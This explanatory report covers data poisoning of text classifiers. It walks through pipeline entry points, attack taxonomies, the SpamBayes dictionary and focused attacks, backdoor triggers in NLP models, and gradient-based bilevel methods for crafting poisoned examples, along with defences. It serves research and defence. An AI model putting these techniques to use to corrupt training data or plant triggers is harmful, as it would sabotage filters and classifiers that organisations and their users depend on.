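# Data poisoning attacks on text classifiers under preprocessing and labelling pipelines

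## What is a poisoning attack on a text classifier, and where can it enter?

A text classifier is a model that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam for an email, or positive or negative for a review. It learns from training data, which consists of texts that are each labelled with a class. Data poisoning means adding or altering training data to change how the trained model behaves. In an evasion attack, by contrast, someone rewords a message to get it past a finished model without changing the model. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008.

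### From a public review to a trained model

Suppose a company trains a classifier on reviews from public app stores to sort opinions about mobile apps by sentiment. Its training pipeline is the series of steps from collected text to trained model, and different people can influence the data at each step.

Collection is the most open entry point, because anyone with a store account can write a review. According to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026), the company processed over 1.3 billion ratings and reviews in 2025 and blocked close to 195 million of them as fraudulent, roughly 15%. It also rejected 1.1 billion attempts to create fraudulent customer accounts. Google blocked 160 million spam ratings and reviews the same year, some inflating an app's score and some deflating it. The totals for blocked ratings and reviews cover only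 what the stores caught, and they don't measure attempts to corrupt a classifier, since people who post fake reviews usually want to move an app's rating. But a poisoner needs much the same things as a review fraudster, namely accounts and text that gets past moderation.

The company then cleans the downloaded data. It might drop duplicates, very short reviews and reviews in other languages. Its own engineers write these rules, so an outsider has to write reviews that pass them. The feasible set is all the examples that would pass the rules and so reach training. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) distinguishes fixed rules, such as a list of permitted words, from rules that depend on the collected data. If the company discards reviews that are far from the average of the collected reviews, the attacker's reviews shift that average and so can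 change which reviews are discarded.

The attacker's power depends largely on how the training data is labelled. If the company uses the star rating as the label, reviewers supply both the text and its label, so an attacker can give a complaint five stars. This is label flipping, a form of poisoning in which the attacker gives training examples the wrong label. If paid annotators label the reviews instead, the attacker controls only the text. He can still use a clean-label attack, in which every poisoned example carries a label that an honest annotator would accept. Attackers are similarly limited in malware detection, where NIST notes that they can submit files to a shared platform but antivirus signatures or other outside methods determine the labels. Clean-label attacks are also harder to spot, because anyone who rereads a flipped example can see that its label is wrong, while a clean-label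 example still looks correct, as *SAGE* (2026) points out. Under weak supervision, where rules or other imperfect automatic sources assign the labels, the attacker's influence depends on how well he can predict the label his text will receive.

Feature extraction turns the text into the numbers a model trains on. The engineers choose the method, but if they build the vocabulary from the collected reviews, the attacker's reviews help determine which words enter it. Many companies also start from a language model that someone else trained and fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on their own examples. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 AI practitioners, and 48.1% reported doing this. Whoever built or hosts the downloaded model can influence the features without writing any reviews.

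An attacker normally can't interfere with the training process. The exception is when a company gives its data to an outside firm and receives a trained model back. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, treats this as a separate scenario because an untrusted trainer controls the learning process as well as the data. The customer can still check the model's accuracy on examples it withheld from the firm.

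Finally, the company retrains because apps and slang change, and each round gives an attacker another chance to poison the collected data. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues examined this for email in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. If an organisation retrains on all incoming mail, it trains on whatever the attacker sends. If staff label the training set by hand, the attack emails still go in, correctly labelled as spam. If the filter retrains only on its own mistakes, the attacker has to write messages that the current filter gets wrong. The poisoned messages must also go through a retraining round before the attacker needs their effect, as Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) observed in *The security of machine learning*.

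It is hard to say how many real systems are open in this way. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 71.6% of practitioners said that outsiders had no access to their training data, and only 6.6% said the data was public. But data that outsiders cannot access may still come from public sources. Of the practitioners with inaccessible data, only 47.1% reported using nothing from public sources, and 10% drew more than three quarters of their data from them. The review company would belong in that last group, because outsiders wrote nearly everything in its database even though they cannot open it. Confirmed incidents are few and mostly concern systems other than text classifiers. Cinà and colleagues list Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which picked up offensive statements from its users, and an extremist group that submitted wrongly labelled pictures to distort Google's image search.

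### What the model learns from words

The simplest form of feature extraction is the bag of words, which records how often each vocabulary word occurs in a document and ignores word order. Suppose a training set contains two reviews, "Good app, good music", labelled positive, and "Slow app", labelled negative. The vocabulary is *app, good, music, slow*, so the first review becomes the counts (1, 2, 1, 0) and the second becomes (1, 0, 0, 1).

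An attacker can poison a filter that ignores word order by sending it an innocent-looking message. Barreno and colleagues describe a spammer who rearranges the words of a planned sales pitch into a harmless remark and sends that first. Both messages contain each word the same number of times, so a filter that learns to accept the remark will also accept the pitch.

A linear classifier gives every word a weight, multiplies each word's count by its weight and adds up the results. A score above zero means positive and one below zero means negative. Training searches for weights that fit the examples. In the toy case, weights of +1 for *good*, −1 for *slow* and 0 for the other two words work, giving the first review a score of 2 and the second −1. Both are classified correctly, so the training error, the share of training examples that the model gets wrong, is zero.

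Most training programs minimise a finer measure of error than the number of mistakes. Linear classifiers often use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − *ys*), where *s* is the score and *y* is +1 for a positive label and −1 for a negative one. The loss is zero only when the score is on the correct side of zero by at least 1, as it is for both toy reviews.

The company cares about the test error, the share of mistakes on reviews that the model did not train on. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test examples that the model classifies correctly, which is one minus the test error on those examples. Suppose the test set holds a positive review, "Good music, no ads", and a negative one, "Not good". Words outside the vocabulary add nothing to the score, so both reviews score +1. The model gets the first right and the second wrong, so its test error is one half.

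Now someone adds a third training review, "Good music", with a negative label. The smallest weights (by sum of squares) that bring the hinge loss to zero on all three examples are +1 for *good* and *app*, and −2 for *music* and *slow*. The training error is still zero, but "Good music, no ads" now scores −1 and "Not good" still scores +1, so the model gets both test reviews wrong. The false label has moved the weight of *music* from 0 to −2. In a real collection, hundreds of honest reviews would mention music and pull its weight back, so the effect of the attack depends heavily on how much of the data the attacker supplies.

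### How much the attacker may add

Steinhardt and colleagues describe poisoning as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker adds ε*n* poisoned examples to *n* clean ones, and the defender trains a model on all of them. The attacker wants the model's loss on new data to be as high as possible. The ratio ε of poisoned to clean examples is the poisoning rate. On a collection of film reviews, their attack raised a linear classifier's test error from 12% to 23% at a poisoning rate of 3%, even though the defender removed outliers before training.

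In the toy example ε is one half, although the poisoned review makes up a third of the final training set. At low rates the difference hardly matters: 300 poisoned reviews added to 10,000 clean ones give a rate of 3% and a share of 2.9%. The difference is larger when researchers alter existing examples instead of adding new ones. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusager, 2026) defines the rate as the fraction of the original training examples that are altered. Flipping 10% of 10,000 labels leaves 9,000 clean examples, whereas adding 10% leaves all 10,000, so the same percentage in two papers can describe different attacks.

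Steinhardt and colleagues adopt the usual rule that the attacker may add examples but not edit existing ones. They reason that systems constantly take in new product reviews and user feedback, while changing stored data would first require breaking into the system. The rule fits the review company, where an attacker can post as many reviews as his accounts allow but cannot rewrite other people's. He may be able to edit his own reviews after posting, but that changes only material he supplied.

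This convention has exceptions, though. NIST defines data poisoning to include modifying training samples as well as inserting them. Some very large datasets are lists of web addresses, and each user downloads their current contents, so an outsider can change existing entries without breaking into anything. *SAGE* cites a finding by Carlini and colleagues that someone could have controlled 0.01% of image collections such as LAION-400M or COYO-700M by buying expired domains that the collections index.

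Researchers have tended to assume that attackers can tamper with more training data than is realistic. Grosse and colleagues compared their survey of practitioners with a review of 16 poisoning papers, mostly on images. In 13 of the papers, attackers tampered with 10–30% of the training data, and in the other three they tampered with more. Among the practitioners, 10–30% was the least common share of data to come from public sources; most reported either very little or a great deal. An attacker would rarely control all the public data a company uses, so realistic poisoning rates are lower than the share of data that is public.

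The assumptions about the attacker's knowledge are also generous. In the game above, he knows the learning algorithm and the whole clean training set, on the principle that security should not depend on secrecy. Knowing the training set is plausible when it consists of public reviews, since he can download the same reviews as the company.

### Names for the attacks

The vocabulary of the field goes back to the three axes that Barreno and colleagues set out, with spam filters as their running example:

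- **Influence.** A *causative* attack changes the training data. An *exploratory* attack exploits the weaknesses of a finished model.
- **Security violation.** An *integrity* attack lets harmful items through, as when spam reaches the inbox. An *availability* attack denies people the use of the system, usually by blocking legitimate items.
- **Specificity.** A *targeted* attack concerns one particular item. An *indiscriminate* attack covers a broad class of them.

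The axes are independent and yield eight classes of attack. All data poisoning is causative, so it covers only four of these classes. For example, poisoning a filter's training data so that it blocks one rival's message is a causative, targeted availability attack.

The second axis assumes a filter with a harmful class to keep out. A sentiment classifier has no such class, so mistaking a complaint for praise, or the reverse, is not an intrusion. When researchers moved beyond security filters, they had to broaden the terms "integrity" and "availability", and they applied them in conflicting ways. Newell, Potharaju and colleagues (2014), in *On the Practicality of Integrity Attacks on Document-Level Sentiment Analysis*, use "integrity attack" for poisoning that lowers a sentiment classifier's accuracy. Steinhardt and colleagues call an attack with the same aim an "indiscriminate availability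 attack". Later papers, such as the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), mostly follow Steinhardt and colleagues and reserve "integrity" for attacks that leave general performance intact.

| Source | Poisoning that lowers accuracy in general | Poisoning that causes only chosen errors |
|---|---|---|
| Barreno and colleagues | Indiscriminate; integrity or availability, depending on the type of error | Targeted; integrity or availability, depending on the type of error |
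| Newell and colleagues | Integrity attack | No separate term |
| Steinhardt and colleagues | Indiscriminate availability attack | Targeted attack |
| NIST | Availability poisoning | Targeted or backdoor poisoning, both integrity violations |
| *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* | Untargeted, indiscriminate or availability attack | Targeted or backdoor attack, both integrity attacks |

From here on, "availability attack" refers to any poisoning intended to lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, regardless of its original name. A targeted attack is intended to cause errors only on chosen inputs. A backdoor attack causes errors only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a particular phrase.

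A backdoor can raise the test error much less than label flipping does. Khan and Abusager tried random label flipping and a backdoor on the same classifiers, using images of handwritten digits. With 20% of the examples altered, label flipping lowered the accuracy of logistic regression, a linear classifier, from 90.1% to 83.0%. The backdoor lowered it only to 89.8%, but the classifier assigned 98.8% of the test images carrying the trigger to the attacker's chosen class. Flipping labels at random is a crude method, and it lowered the accuracy of a random forest, a model built from many decision trees, by less than one percentage point.

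Text backdoors can be even harder to notice. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020), the attackers typically inserted between 1 and 50 examples to turn phrases such as film titles into triggers for positive sentiment, without affecting accuracy on other inputs. Backdoor attacks normally require control over the input at the time of use, as *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) notes, because someone has to add the trigger. An attacker whose trigger is a film title doesn't need that control, because ordinary reviewers name the film in their reviews.

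The rest of this report mainly covers availability attacks. They are the easier kind to notice, and NIST observes that monitoring standard measures such as accuracy usually reveals them, but this depends on a test set the attacker has not touched. If a company sets aside a random tenth of its collected reviews for testing, about a tenth of the poisoned reviews will end up in the test set. If star ratings serve as labels, the company's accuracy figure will then partly measure agreement with the attacker.

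## How can a few emails disable a spam filter?

A Bayesian spam filter counts how many spam emails and how many legitimate emails have contained each word, and uses those counts to judge new messages. Such filters became popular in 2002, when the essay *A Plan for Spam* presented them as a long-term solution. By late 2004 they had fallen out of favour, partly because of what *Scalable Centralized Bayesian Spam Mitigation with Bogofilter* (Blosser and Josephsen, 2004) called "real and imagined vulnerabilities".

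### The dispute over Bayesian poisoning

People used "Bayesian poisoning" to mean both evasion and data poisoning. Padding a spam message with innocent words to get it past the filter is evasion. It becomes data poisoning only if the filter then trains on the padded message and learns something false from it.

*Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) pointed out that opinions on whether either worked tended to follow commercial interests. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filter, said that poisoning worked. Process Software, whose product was Bayesian, said it had little effect. Paul Graham, who wrote the 2002 essay, also said it had little effect, arguing that a spammer needs words that are unusually common in one person's legitimate mail, such as the names of friends, and cannot find out what they are. In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) put his own filtering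 rate at over 99.7%.

Graham-Cumming, who belonged to the project behind the POPFile filter, tested the argument in 2004. When he padded a short spam message with random words, only 0.04% of the modified copies got through. He then sent a single user 10,000 padded messages, each with a remote image that reported whether the message had arrived. A second Bayesian filter learned from these reports and found a small set of words that could get spam delivered. The attack worked, but a user could stop it by blocking remote images. There was also an easier way to find such words. In a discussion-group post, *spam classification breaker*, Graham-Cumming (2004) looked at the uncommon words that appeared near his email address in public and found that his filter treated around 40% of them as purely legitimate, so some of the vocabulary that Graham thought private was available on the web.

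Other tests gave conflicting results. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu trained the SpamBayes filter on 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate emails, then padded one short spam message in 1,000 different ways. With 100 random dictionary words added, SpamBayes caught 22 of the 1,000 versions and was unsure about the rest. With 100 common English words added, it accepted 943 as legitimate. A second filter, CRM114, let none of the padded versions through. Critics objected that the test emails had very little header information, which most filters use heavily.

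Padding spam with random words could even make it easier to catch, because spammers who did this had accidentally poisoned the filters against such words. Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) explains that most words in a dictionary are uncommon, and that the repeated padding made an uncommon word more likely to have appeared in the spam a filter had processed than in the legitimate mail.

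Few of these experiments deliberately changed what a filter learned. In one that did, reported in 2004 and summarised by Graham-Cumming, Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam used for training and testing. The filter's precision, the share of flagged messages that were spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. Graham-Cumming instead sent a filter spam messages that each contained a single made-up word, so that every genuine spam word would appear in a smaller share of all spam and count for less. The filter's detection rate fell from 99.80% to just under 97%. But getting 101 spam messages delivered took 341,700 extra messages, about 34 times as many as the test mailbox held. He concluded that Bayesian poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable".

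Two years later, Nelson and colleagues showed that an attacker needs far fewer messages if he instead tries to make the filter mark legitimate mail as spam. A user who keeps finding real messages in the spam folder will either switch the filter off or search through the spam regularly, and in both cases will see the advertisements.

### How SpamBayes scores a message

Nelson and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a spam filter that people had downloaded over 700,000 times. The filter splits each email into tokens, which include words, parts of web addresses and header items. Unlike a bag-of-words model, it records only whether a token occurs in an email, not how often. It then scores the email in four steps.

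**Raw score.** Let *p* be the share of spam training emails that contain a token, and *q* the share of legitimate ones. The token's raw score is

*r* = *p* / (*p* + *q*),

which runs from 0 for a token seen only in legitimate mail to 1 for a token seen only in spam.

**Smoothing.** A token that has appeared just once, in a spam email, would have a raw score of 1 and could dominate any message that contained it. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, describes how SpamBayes prevents this by pulling the scores of rare tokens towards a neutral value. With the default settings, a token found in *n* training emails gets the score

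*f* = (0.5 + *nr*) / (1 + *n*).

A token that the filter has never seen scores 0.5, and the more often a token occurs, the closer *f* comes to *r*.

**Combination.** SpamBayes ignores tokens that score between 0.4 and 0.6, and of the rest it uses at most the 150 that are furthest from 0.5. It combines them by Fisher's method, a statistical test for pooling independent pieces of evidence. For *m* tokens,

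*S* = 1 − χ²(−2 Σ ln *f*),

where χ² is the cumulative chi-square distribution with 2*m* degrees of freedom. *S* is the probability that *m* random numbers between 0 and 1 would have a smaller product than the *m* token scores. If the message is full of low-scoring tokens, the product is tiny and *S* is close to 0. The same formula with 1 − *f* in place of *f* gives *H*, the evidence that the message is legitimate. The message score is

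*I* = (1 + *S* − *H*) / 2.

A message that scores up to 0.15 counts as legitimate, one that scores above 0.9 counts as spam, and anything in between is "unsure". Nelson and colleagues regard a legitimate email marked unsure as nearly as harmful as one marked spam, because the user has to go looking for it either way.

### Why rare words matter most

Suppose an organisation trains SpamBayes on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails. The name of a small supplier appears in 10 of the legitimate emails and in no spam, so its raw score is 0. An attacker sends 101 emails that contain the name, and the filter trains on them as spam. The name now appears in 101 of 5,101 spam emails, or 1.98%, and still in 0.2% of the legitimate ones. Its raw score is therefore 1.98 / (1.98 + 0.2), or about 0.91.

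A common word such as *meeting* might occur in 1,000 of the legitimate emails and 50 of the spam emails, which gives it a raw score of about 0.05. If the attack emails also contain it, it occurs in 2.96% of the spam and 20% of the legitimate mail, and its score rises only to 0.13. The attack adds about two percentage points to the share of spam containing each word, which is ten times the supplier's share of legitimate mail but only a tenth of *meeting*'s.

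After smoothing, the scores are as follows:

| Token | Legitimate emails with it | Spam emails with it | Score before attack | After 10 attack emails | After 101 attack emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never seen before | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| Supplier's name | 10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| *meeting* | 1,000 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

Smoothing protects the filter from a token seen once but gives almost no protection against one the attacker repeats in 101 emails.

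A few such words can change how SpamBayes classifies a message. Before the attack, a short legitimate email scores about 0.003 if SpamBayes uses only three of its tokens, each as rare as the supplier's name. If the attack emails contained one of those tokens, the score rises to about 0.25 and SpamBayes labels the message unsure. The score is 0.61 with two of the tokens and 0.98 with all three, which is well inside the range for spam.

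Nelson describes a trade-off for the attacker. Rare words are the easiest to corrupt, but any one rare word is unlikely to appear in the victim's future mail. An attacker who doesn't know which rare words the victim will receive has to corrupt a great many of them at once.

### Why the attacker adds every word he can

Nelson and colleagues derive this strategy from the scoring rule. The attacker wants to choose words for an attack email that maximize the expected score of the next legitimate message. Adding one word to the attack email doesn't affect the score of any other word, so the attacker can decide on each word separately. Raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it. Adding another word therefore never hurts the attack, so the best attack email contains every possible token.

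The attacker's knowledge determines how closely he can approach this ideal. If he knows only the victim's language, he can include a whole dictionary, which is called a dictionary attack. If he knows what a particular message will say, he can use a focused attack, which needs only the words of that message and does the same damage to its target with a much shorter email.

Adding more words to an attack email helps the attacker, with two exceptions that Nelson identifies in an appendix to his thesis. The first can occur when spam greatly outnumbers legitimate mail, because SpamBayes scores tokens as if the two were equally common. Including a rare word in the attack can then give that word a lower spam score than leaving it out would. With the default settings, this requires at least seven times as much spam as legitimate mail, and more if the attacker sends more than one email. None of his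 experiments used a ratio close to that.

The second exception arises because SpamBayes ignores tokens with scores near 0.5. Suppose a message has two usable tokens, with scores of 0.12 and 0.39. The message scores 0.16, so SpamBayes labels it unsure. If an attack raises the second token's score to 0.5, SpamBayes ignores that token, and the message scores 0.12 and counts as legitimate. This cannot happen in a message with more than 150 tokens outside the ignored range, because another token replaces the one that drops out. Finding the best set of words would require knowing the victim's future messages, so Nelson settled for the simpler rule.

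The dictionary attack is a clean-label attack, meaning that it needs no false labels. In these experiments the attacker controls the body of his emails but not the headers, and the victim always trains on the emails as spam, which is the correct label. The attack works because the learning rule counts every word in a spam email as evidence of spam. A user might still delete the attack emails before training, but Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, thought that only the most sophisticated users would have any idea which spam could damage the filter.

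An attacker whose emails enter the training set as legitimate can also get later spam past the filter. Nelson combined the text of ordinary emails with the headers that a spammer planned to use later. When these emails made up 1% of the training set, SpamBayes missed more than 80% of the spammer's later messages, compared with about 10% before the attack. It works only if the user mistakes the emails for legitimate mail or neglects to correct the filter.

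### What the dictionary attack did

Nelson and colleagues ran their experiments on the TREC 2005 spam corpus, a public collection of 92,189 emails, of which 52,790 are spam. Its legitimate mail comes largely from the energy company Enron, whose emails became public as evidence in a trial. They drew 10,000 emails, half of them spam, and repeatedly trained the filter on nine tenths and tested it on the remaining tenth. They compared three sources of words:

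- the Aspell dictionary, a list of 98,568 English words for spell-checking
- the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of postings to Usenet, an internet discussion system
- a simulated "optimal" attack that included every possible token

Adding 101 attack emails with the Usenet words, or 1% of the training set, made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. When Nelson repeated the experiment for his thesis, using realistic spam headers on the attack emails, he got 37%. The optimal attack reached 96% and the Aspell attack 18%. Reducing the training set from 10,000 to 2,000 emails, or changing the share of spam in it, made little difference.

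The Usenet list is shorter than the Aspell dictionary, yet it did twice the damage because it includes slang and common misspellings. About 26,600 of its words occur in the TREC emails, compared with 16,100 of the Aspell words. The other words in each list have no effect. Nelson also tried only the 25,000 most frequent Usenet words, and these did about as much damage as the entire Aspell dictionary.

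In a separate test on inboxes of about 1,000 emails, SpamBayes delivered 97% of legitimate mail when there was no attack. After a Usenet attack amounting to 1% of the inbox, it delivered 47%, marked 29% as unsure and sent 24% to the spam folder. The share of spam that it correctly identified rose from 80% to 99%, so an administrator who tracked only that figure would have thought the filter had improved.

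### What the attack costs

The 1% figure counts messages, but the attack messages are very long. Each Usenet attack email is about 300 times as long as the average email in the corpus. At 204 attack emails, 2% of the total, the Usenet attack contains about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original training data, and the Aspell attack about 7 times as many. The Usenet attacker therefore supplies roughly 86% of the training tokens.

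Mason (2008) raised this point soon after the results appeared, in *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, and suggested limiting the number of tokens that the filter learns from any one message. He had co-written the 2004 report on common words, and he considered the new attack very similar to what that report described.

Nelson examined a related remedy, leaving very long emails out of training. Fewer than 1% of the legitimate TREC emails have more than 5,000 tokens, so a limit at that length would seem to exclude little legitimate mail, but real mail may be longer because the corpus lacks many of the original attachments. The attacker can also divide his dictionary among several emails. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, he would need 18 emails to cover the 90,000 Usenet words once, and about 1,800 to repeat each word 101 times. That is more than a few emails, but far fewer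 than the 341,700 in Graham-Cumming's test. With the shorter Usenet list, the same repetition would take about 500.

There is little evidence that spammers used the attack. Mason wrote that he had not seen them use the methods from his report in the four years since it came out. But Nelson reproduced several emails that his colleagues had received between 2006 and 2010. They consisted of unconnected words, some very rare, and at least one wasn't selling anything. He took them as strong evidence of possible attacks on his colleagues' filters, though he had not seen them in the numbers needed to poison a large commercial service. The messages alone don't establish what their senders intended, because spammers also padded emails with random words just to evade filters.

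### Blocking one particular email

The focused attack avoids the problem of size because its emails can be of ordinary length. Nelson and colleagues imagine a company that wants to keep a rival's bid from reaching a customer. It sends the customer spam containing words that the bid is likely to include, such as the names of the rival, its products and its employees. The spam scores of the words in these emails rise sharply, while those of all other words fall slightly because each now occurs in a smaller share of the spam.

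In the 2008 experiments, the attacker sent 300 emails to an inbox of 5,000 and tried to block 20 randomly chosen legitimate messages, one at a time. The filter misclassified 60% of the targets when the attacker had a 30% chance of guessing each token, and 32% when the attacker had a 50% chance but sent only 100 emails.

Nelson's later version was much more effective. With 101 attack emails in an inbox of 10,000, an attacker who knew half of the tokens in the target email got that email misclassified over 90% of the time. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because Nelson gave the attacker a fixed fraction of the tokens instead of a separate chance of guessing each one, and used only target emails with more than 100 tokens.

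The attack succeeds more often when the attacker knows more of the target email. In inboxes of about 1,000 emails, again with 1% of them poisoned, Nelson found that an attacker who knew 10% of the target's tokens diverted 22% of targets, all to "unsure". Knowing 30% of the tokens diverted 70% of targets, and knowing 50% diverted 94%. An attacker who knew the entire message always succeeded, and 86% of targets went to the spam folder. An attacker targeting rival bids that follow a common template would be towards the upper end of this range.

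### Moving the thresholds

Nelson and colleagues tested RONI (Reject On Negative Impact), which screens out harmful emails before training. They also tested a defence that leaves the attack emails in the training set and changes the filter's thresholds instead. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so the fixed thresholds of 0.15 and 0.9 no longer separate them. New thresholds could do so if legitimate messages still score lower than spam.

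The dynamic-threshold defence trains the filter on half of the emails and scores the other half. For any candidate threshold *t*, it counts the spam emails that score below *t* and the legitimate emails that score above it, then calculates the spam share of these misplaced emails. It sets the lower threshold where that share is 5% and the upper one where it is 95%. A second version uses 10% and 90%, which narrows the "unsure" range.

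With these thresholds, the filter never sent legitimate mail to the spam folder at any strength of dictionary attack tested, and it marked only a moderate amount of it as unsure. But it also marked almost all spam as unsure, even when attack emails made up just 1% of the inbox, so the user has to sort nearly all of the spam by hand.

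## How does an attacker compute the most damaging training examples?

The dictionary attack requires no search because SpamBayes scores each word separately. Most classifiers learn all their weights together, so the effect of a poisoned example depends on every other example in the training set. An attacker with a limited number of examples has to predict how training on them will change the victim's model.

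### A classifier with one feature

Suppose each text is reduced to a single number, and the training set has 100 negative examples at −1 and 100 positive ones at +1. The classifier computes the mean of each class, puts its boundary halfway between the two means, at 0, and labels everything above the boundary positive.

An attacker now adds six examples at −10, labelled positive. The positive mean falls from 1 to (100 − 60) / 106, or about 0.38. The negative mean stays at −1, so the boundary moves to about −0.31. In general, *k* examples at −*d* with positive labels move the boundary to

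*b* = −*k*(*d* + 1) / (2(100 + *k*)).

| Poisoned examples | Position | New boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | −1 | −0.06 |
| 6 | −10 | −0.31 |
| 12 | −10 | −0.59 |
| 6 | −20 | −0.59 |
| 1 | −201 | −1.00 |

Doubling the number of examples has about the same effect as doubling their distance. The examples at −1 are ordinary negative texts with the wrong label, and the attacker would need about 45 of them to match the effect of six at −10. A single example can move the boundary any distance if it lies far enough away, so the problem only makes sense if there is a limit on where the attacker can place examples. Examples at −10 would also be easy to spot, and attacks built to pass outlier removal use examples closer to the clean data.

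Moving the boundary doesn't necessarily cause errors. With the boundary at −0.31, the classifier still labels every example at −1 and +1 correctly. If each class followed a bell curve around its mean with a standard deviation of 1, the error rate for both classes would start at 15.9%. Moving the boundary would raise it to 24.5% for negative examples but lower it to 9.5% for positive ones. With equal numbers of each, the overall error rate would rise only to 17.0%. An attacker who wants errors should therefore maximise the test loss directly.

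### One optimisation problem inside another

The general problem has two levels:

maximise *L*(θ̂; *V*) over *P*,

where θ̂ is the θ that minimises *L*(θ; *D* ∪ *P*) + λ‖θ‖².

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *D* is the clean training set, with *n* examples.
- *P* is the set of poisoned examples. The attacker chooses up to ε*n* of them from the feasible set.
- θ stands for the model's parameters, which in a linear classifier are the word weights. θ̂ is the set of values that training produces.
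- *L*(θ; *S*) is the total loss of a model with parameters θ on a set of examples *S*.
- *V* is a set of clean examples on which the attacker measures the damage. It stands in for the victim's future inputs, which he cannot see.
- λ‖θ‖² is a penalty on large weights, and λ sets its strength.

The victim solves the inner problem by training on all the data, clean and poisoned. The attacker solves the outer problem, and every change he makes to *P* changes the victim's solution, θ̂. In the one-dimensional example, a simple formula gives θ̂. For logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, a program has to find θ̂ by numerical search.

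The outer problem is hard even when the inner one is easy. Training a linear classifier usually means minimising a bowl-shaped (convex) function with a single lowest value, but the attacker's objective can have many peaks. An attacker who climbs uphill may therefore stop at a peak that isn't the highest, as *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) notes. In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) tried to find the highest peak by rewriting the two-level problem exactly as a single-level one and giving it to a solver that can, in principle, prove an attack optimal. Simple uphill searches produced attacks that lowered performance on most of their eight datasets. The new formulation gave much tighter upper limits on the damage any attack could do, but it was still difficult to prove that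 a particular attack was the best possible.

### Which way to move a poisoned example

Most attacks use gradient ascent, changing a poisoned example in small steps in the direction that raises the attacker's objective fastest. The example affects *L*(θ̂; *V*) only through training, so the attacker must work out how the trained parameters θ̂ change when the example changes. Implicit differentiation computes this from a condition that the trained model must satisfy.

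In the one-dimensional example, the positive mean *m* is the value that minimises half the sum of squared distances to the 106 positive examples. At the minimum the derivative is zero, so 106*m* − Σ*x*ᵢ = 0. This equation still holds after the attacker moves one poisoned example *x*, so differentiating it with respect to *x* gives 106(d*m*/d*x*) − 1 = 0, or d*m*/d*x* = 1/106. The boundary moves half as far as the mean, so moving one poisoned example one unit further left shifts the boundary by 1/212, or about 0.005.

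The same steps work for a model with many parameters. Let *J* be the victim's full training objective. At θ̂ its gradient with respect to θ is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to the features *x* of one poisoned example gives

*H*(dθ̂/d*x*) + *M* = 0, and so dθ̂/d*x* = −*H*⁻¹*M*.

*H* is the matrix of second derivatives of *J* with respect to θ. *M* contains the derivatives with respect to *x* of the gradient that the poisoned example contributes to *J*. By the chain rule, the gradient of the attacker's objective is

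−*M*ᵀ*H*⁻¹∇*L*(θ̂; *V*),

where ∇*L* is the gradient with respect to θ. In the one-dimensional example, *H* is 106 and *M* is −1. *H* grows as the victim adds clean data, which is why each poisoned example has less effect in a larger training set.

Working with *H* takes the most computation. A bag-of-words classifier with 10,000 words has a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix, or 100 million entries, and solving the equations directly takes on the order of a trillion operations. The attacker can use one solution for all the poisoned examples, but has to retrain the model and solve again after every step. This is manageable for a linear classifier, but a neural network with a million parameters would need a matrix of a trillion entries, so attackers have to approximate. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) tests one such approximation on problems that include poisoning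 a handwritten-digit classifier.

### From support vector machines to machine teaching

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) applied this idea to the support vector machine (SVM), whose linear form is a classifier trained with the hinge loss and a penalty on large weights. Training examples that an SVM classifies correctly by a wide enough margin have no influence on it. The others, called support vectors, lie exactly on the margin or on the wrong side of it. As long as no example moves between these three groups, the trained model changes smoothly when the poisoned example moves slightly. The equations for this change involve only the support vectors on the margin, so the matrix to invert can be quite small.

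The attacker copies an example from one class, gives it the other label and adds it to the training set. The attacker then retrains the SVM, computes the gradient of the hinge loss on a validation set, moves the example a small fixed step in that direction and repeats until the loss stops rising. The search stalls if the example moves outside the SVM's margin on the side that matches its new label, because it then has no influence on the SVM. With a linear SVM, the loss can keep rising as the example moves away, so Biggio and colleagues also had to limit how far it could move.

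The attack was tested on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images. In the reported runs, one poisoned image raised the test error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The starting image already had a flipped label, and altering the image did much more damage than flipping the label alone.

One poisoned image in a training set of 100 is a poisoning rate of about 1%, but results from such a small training set don't carry over to larger ones. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, criticised early evaluations for using very small datasets and not comparing different attacks. They ran four newer attacks on a linear SVM that distinguishes 1s from 7s, and found that a poisoning rate of 3% raised the error by less than four percentage points.

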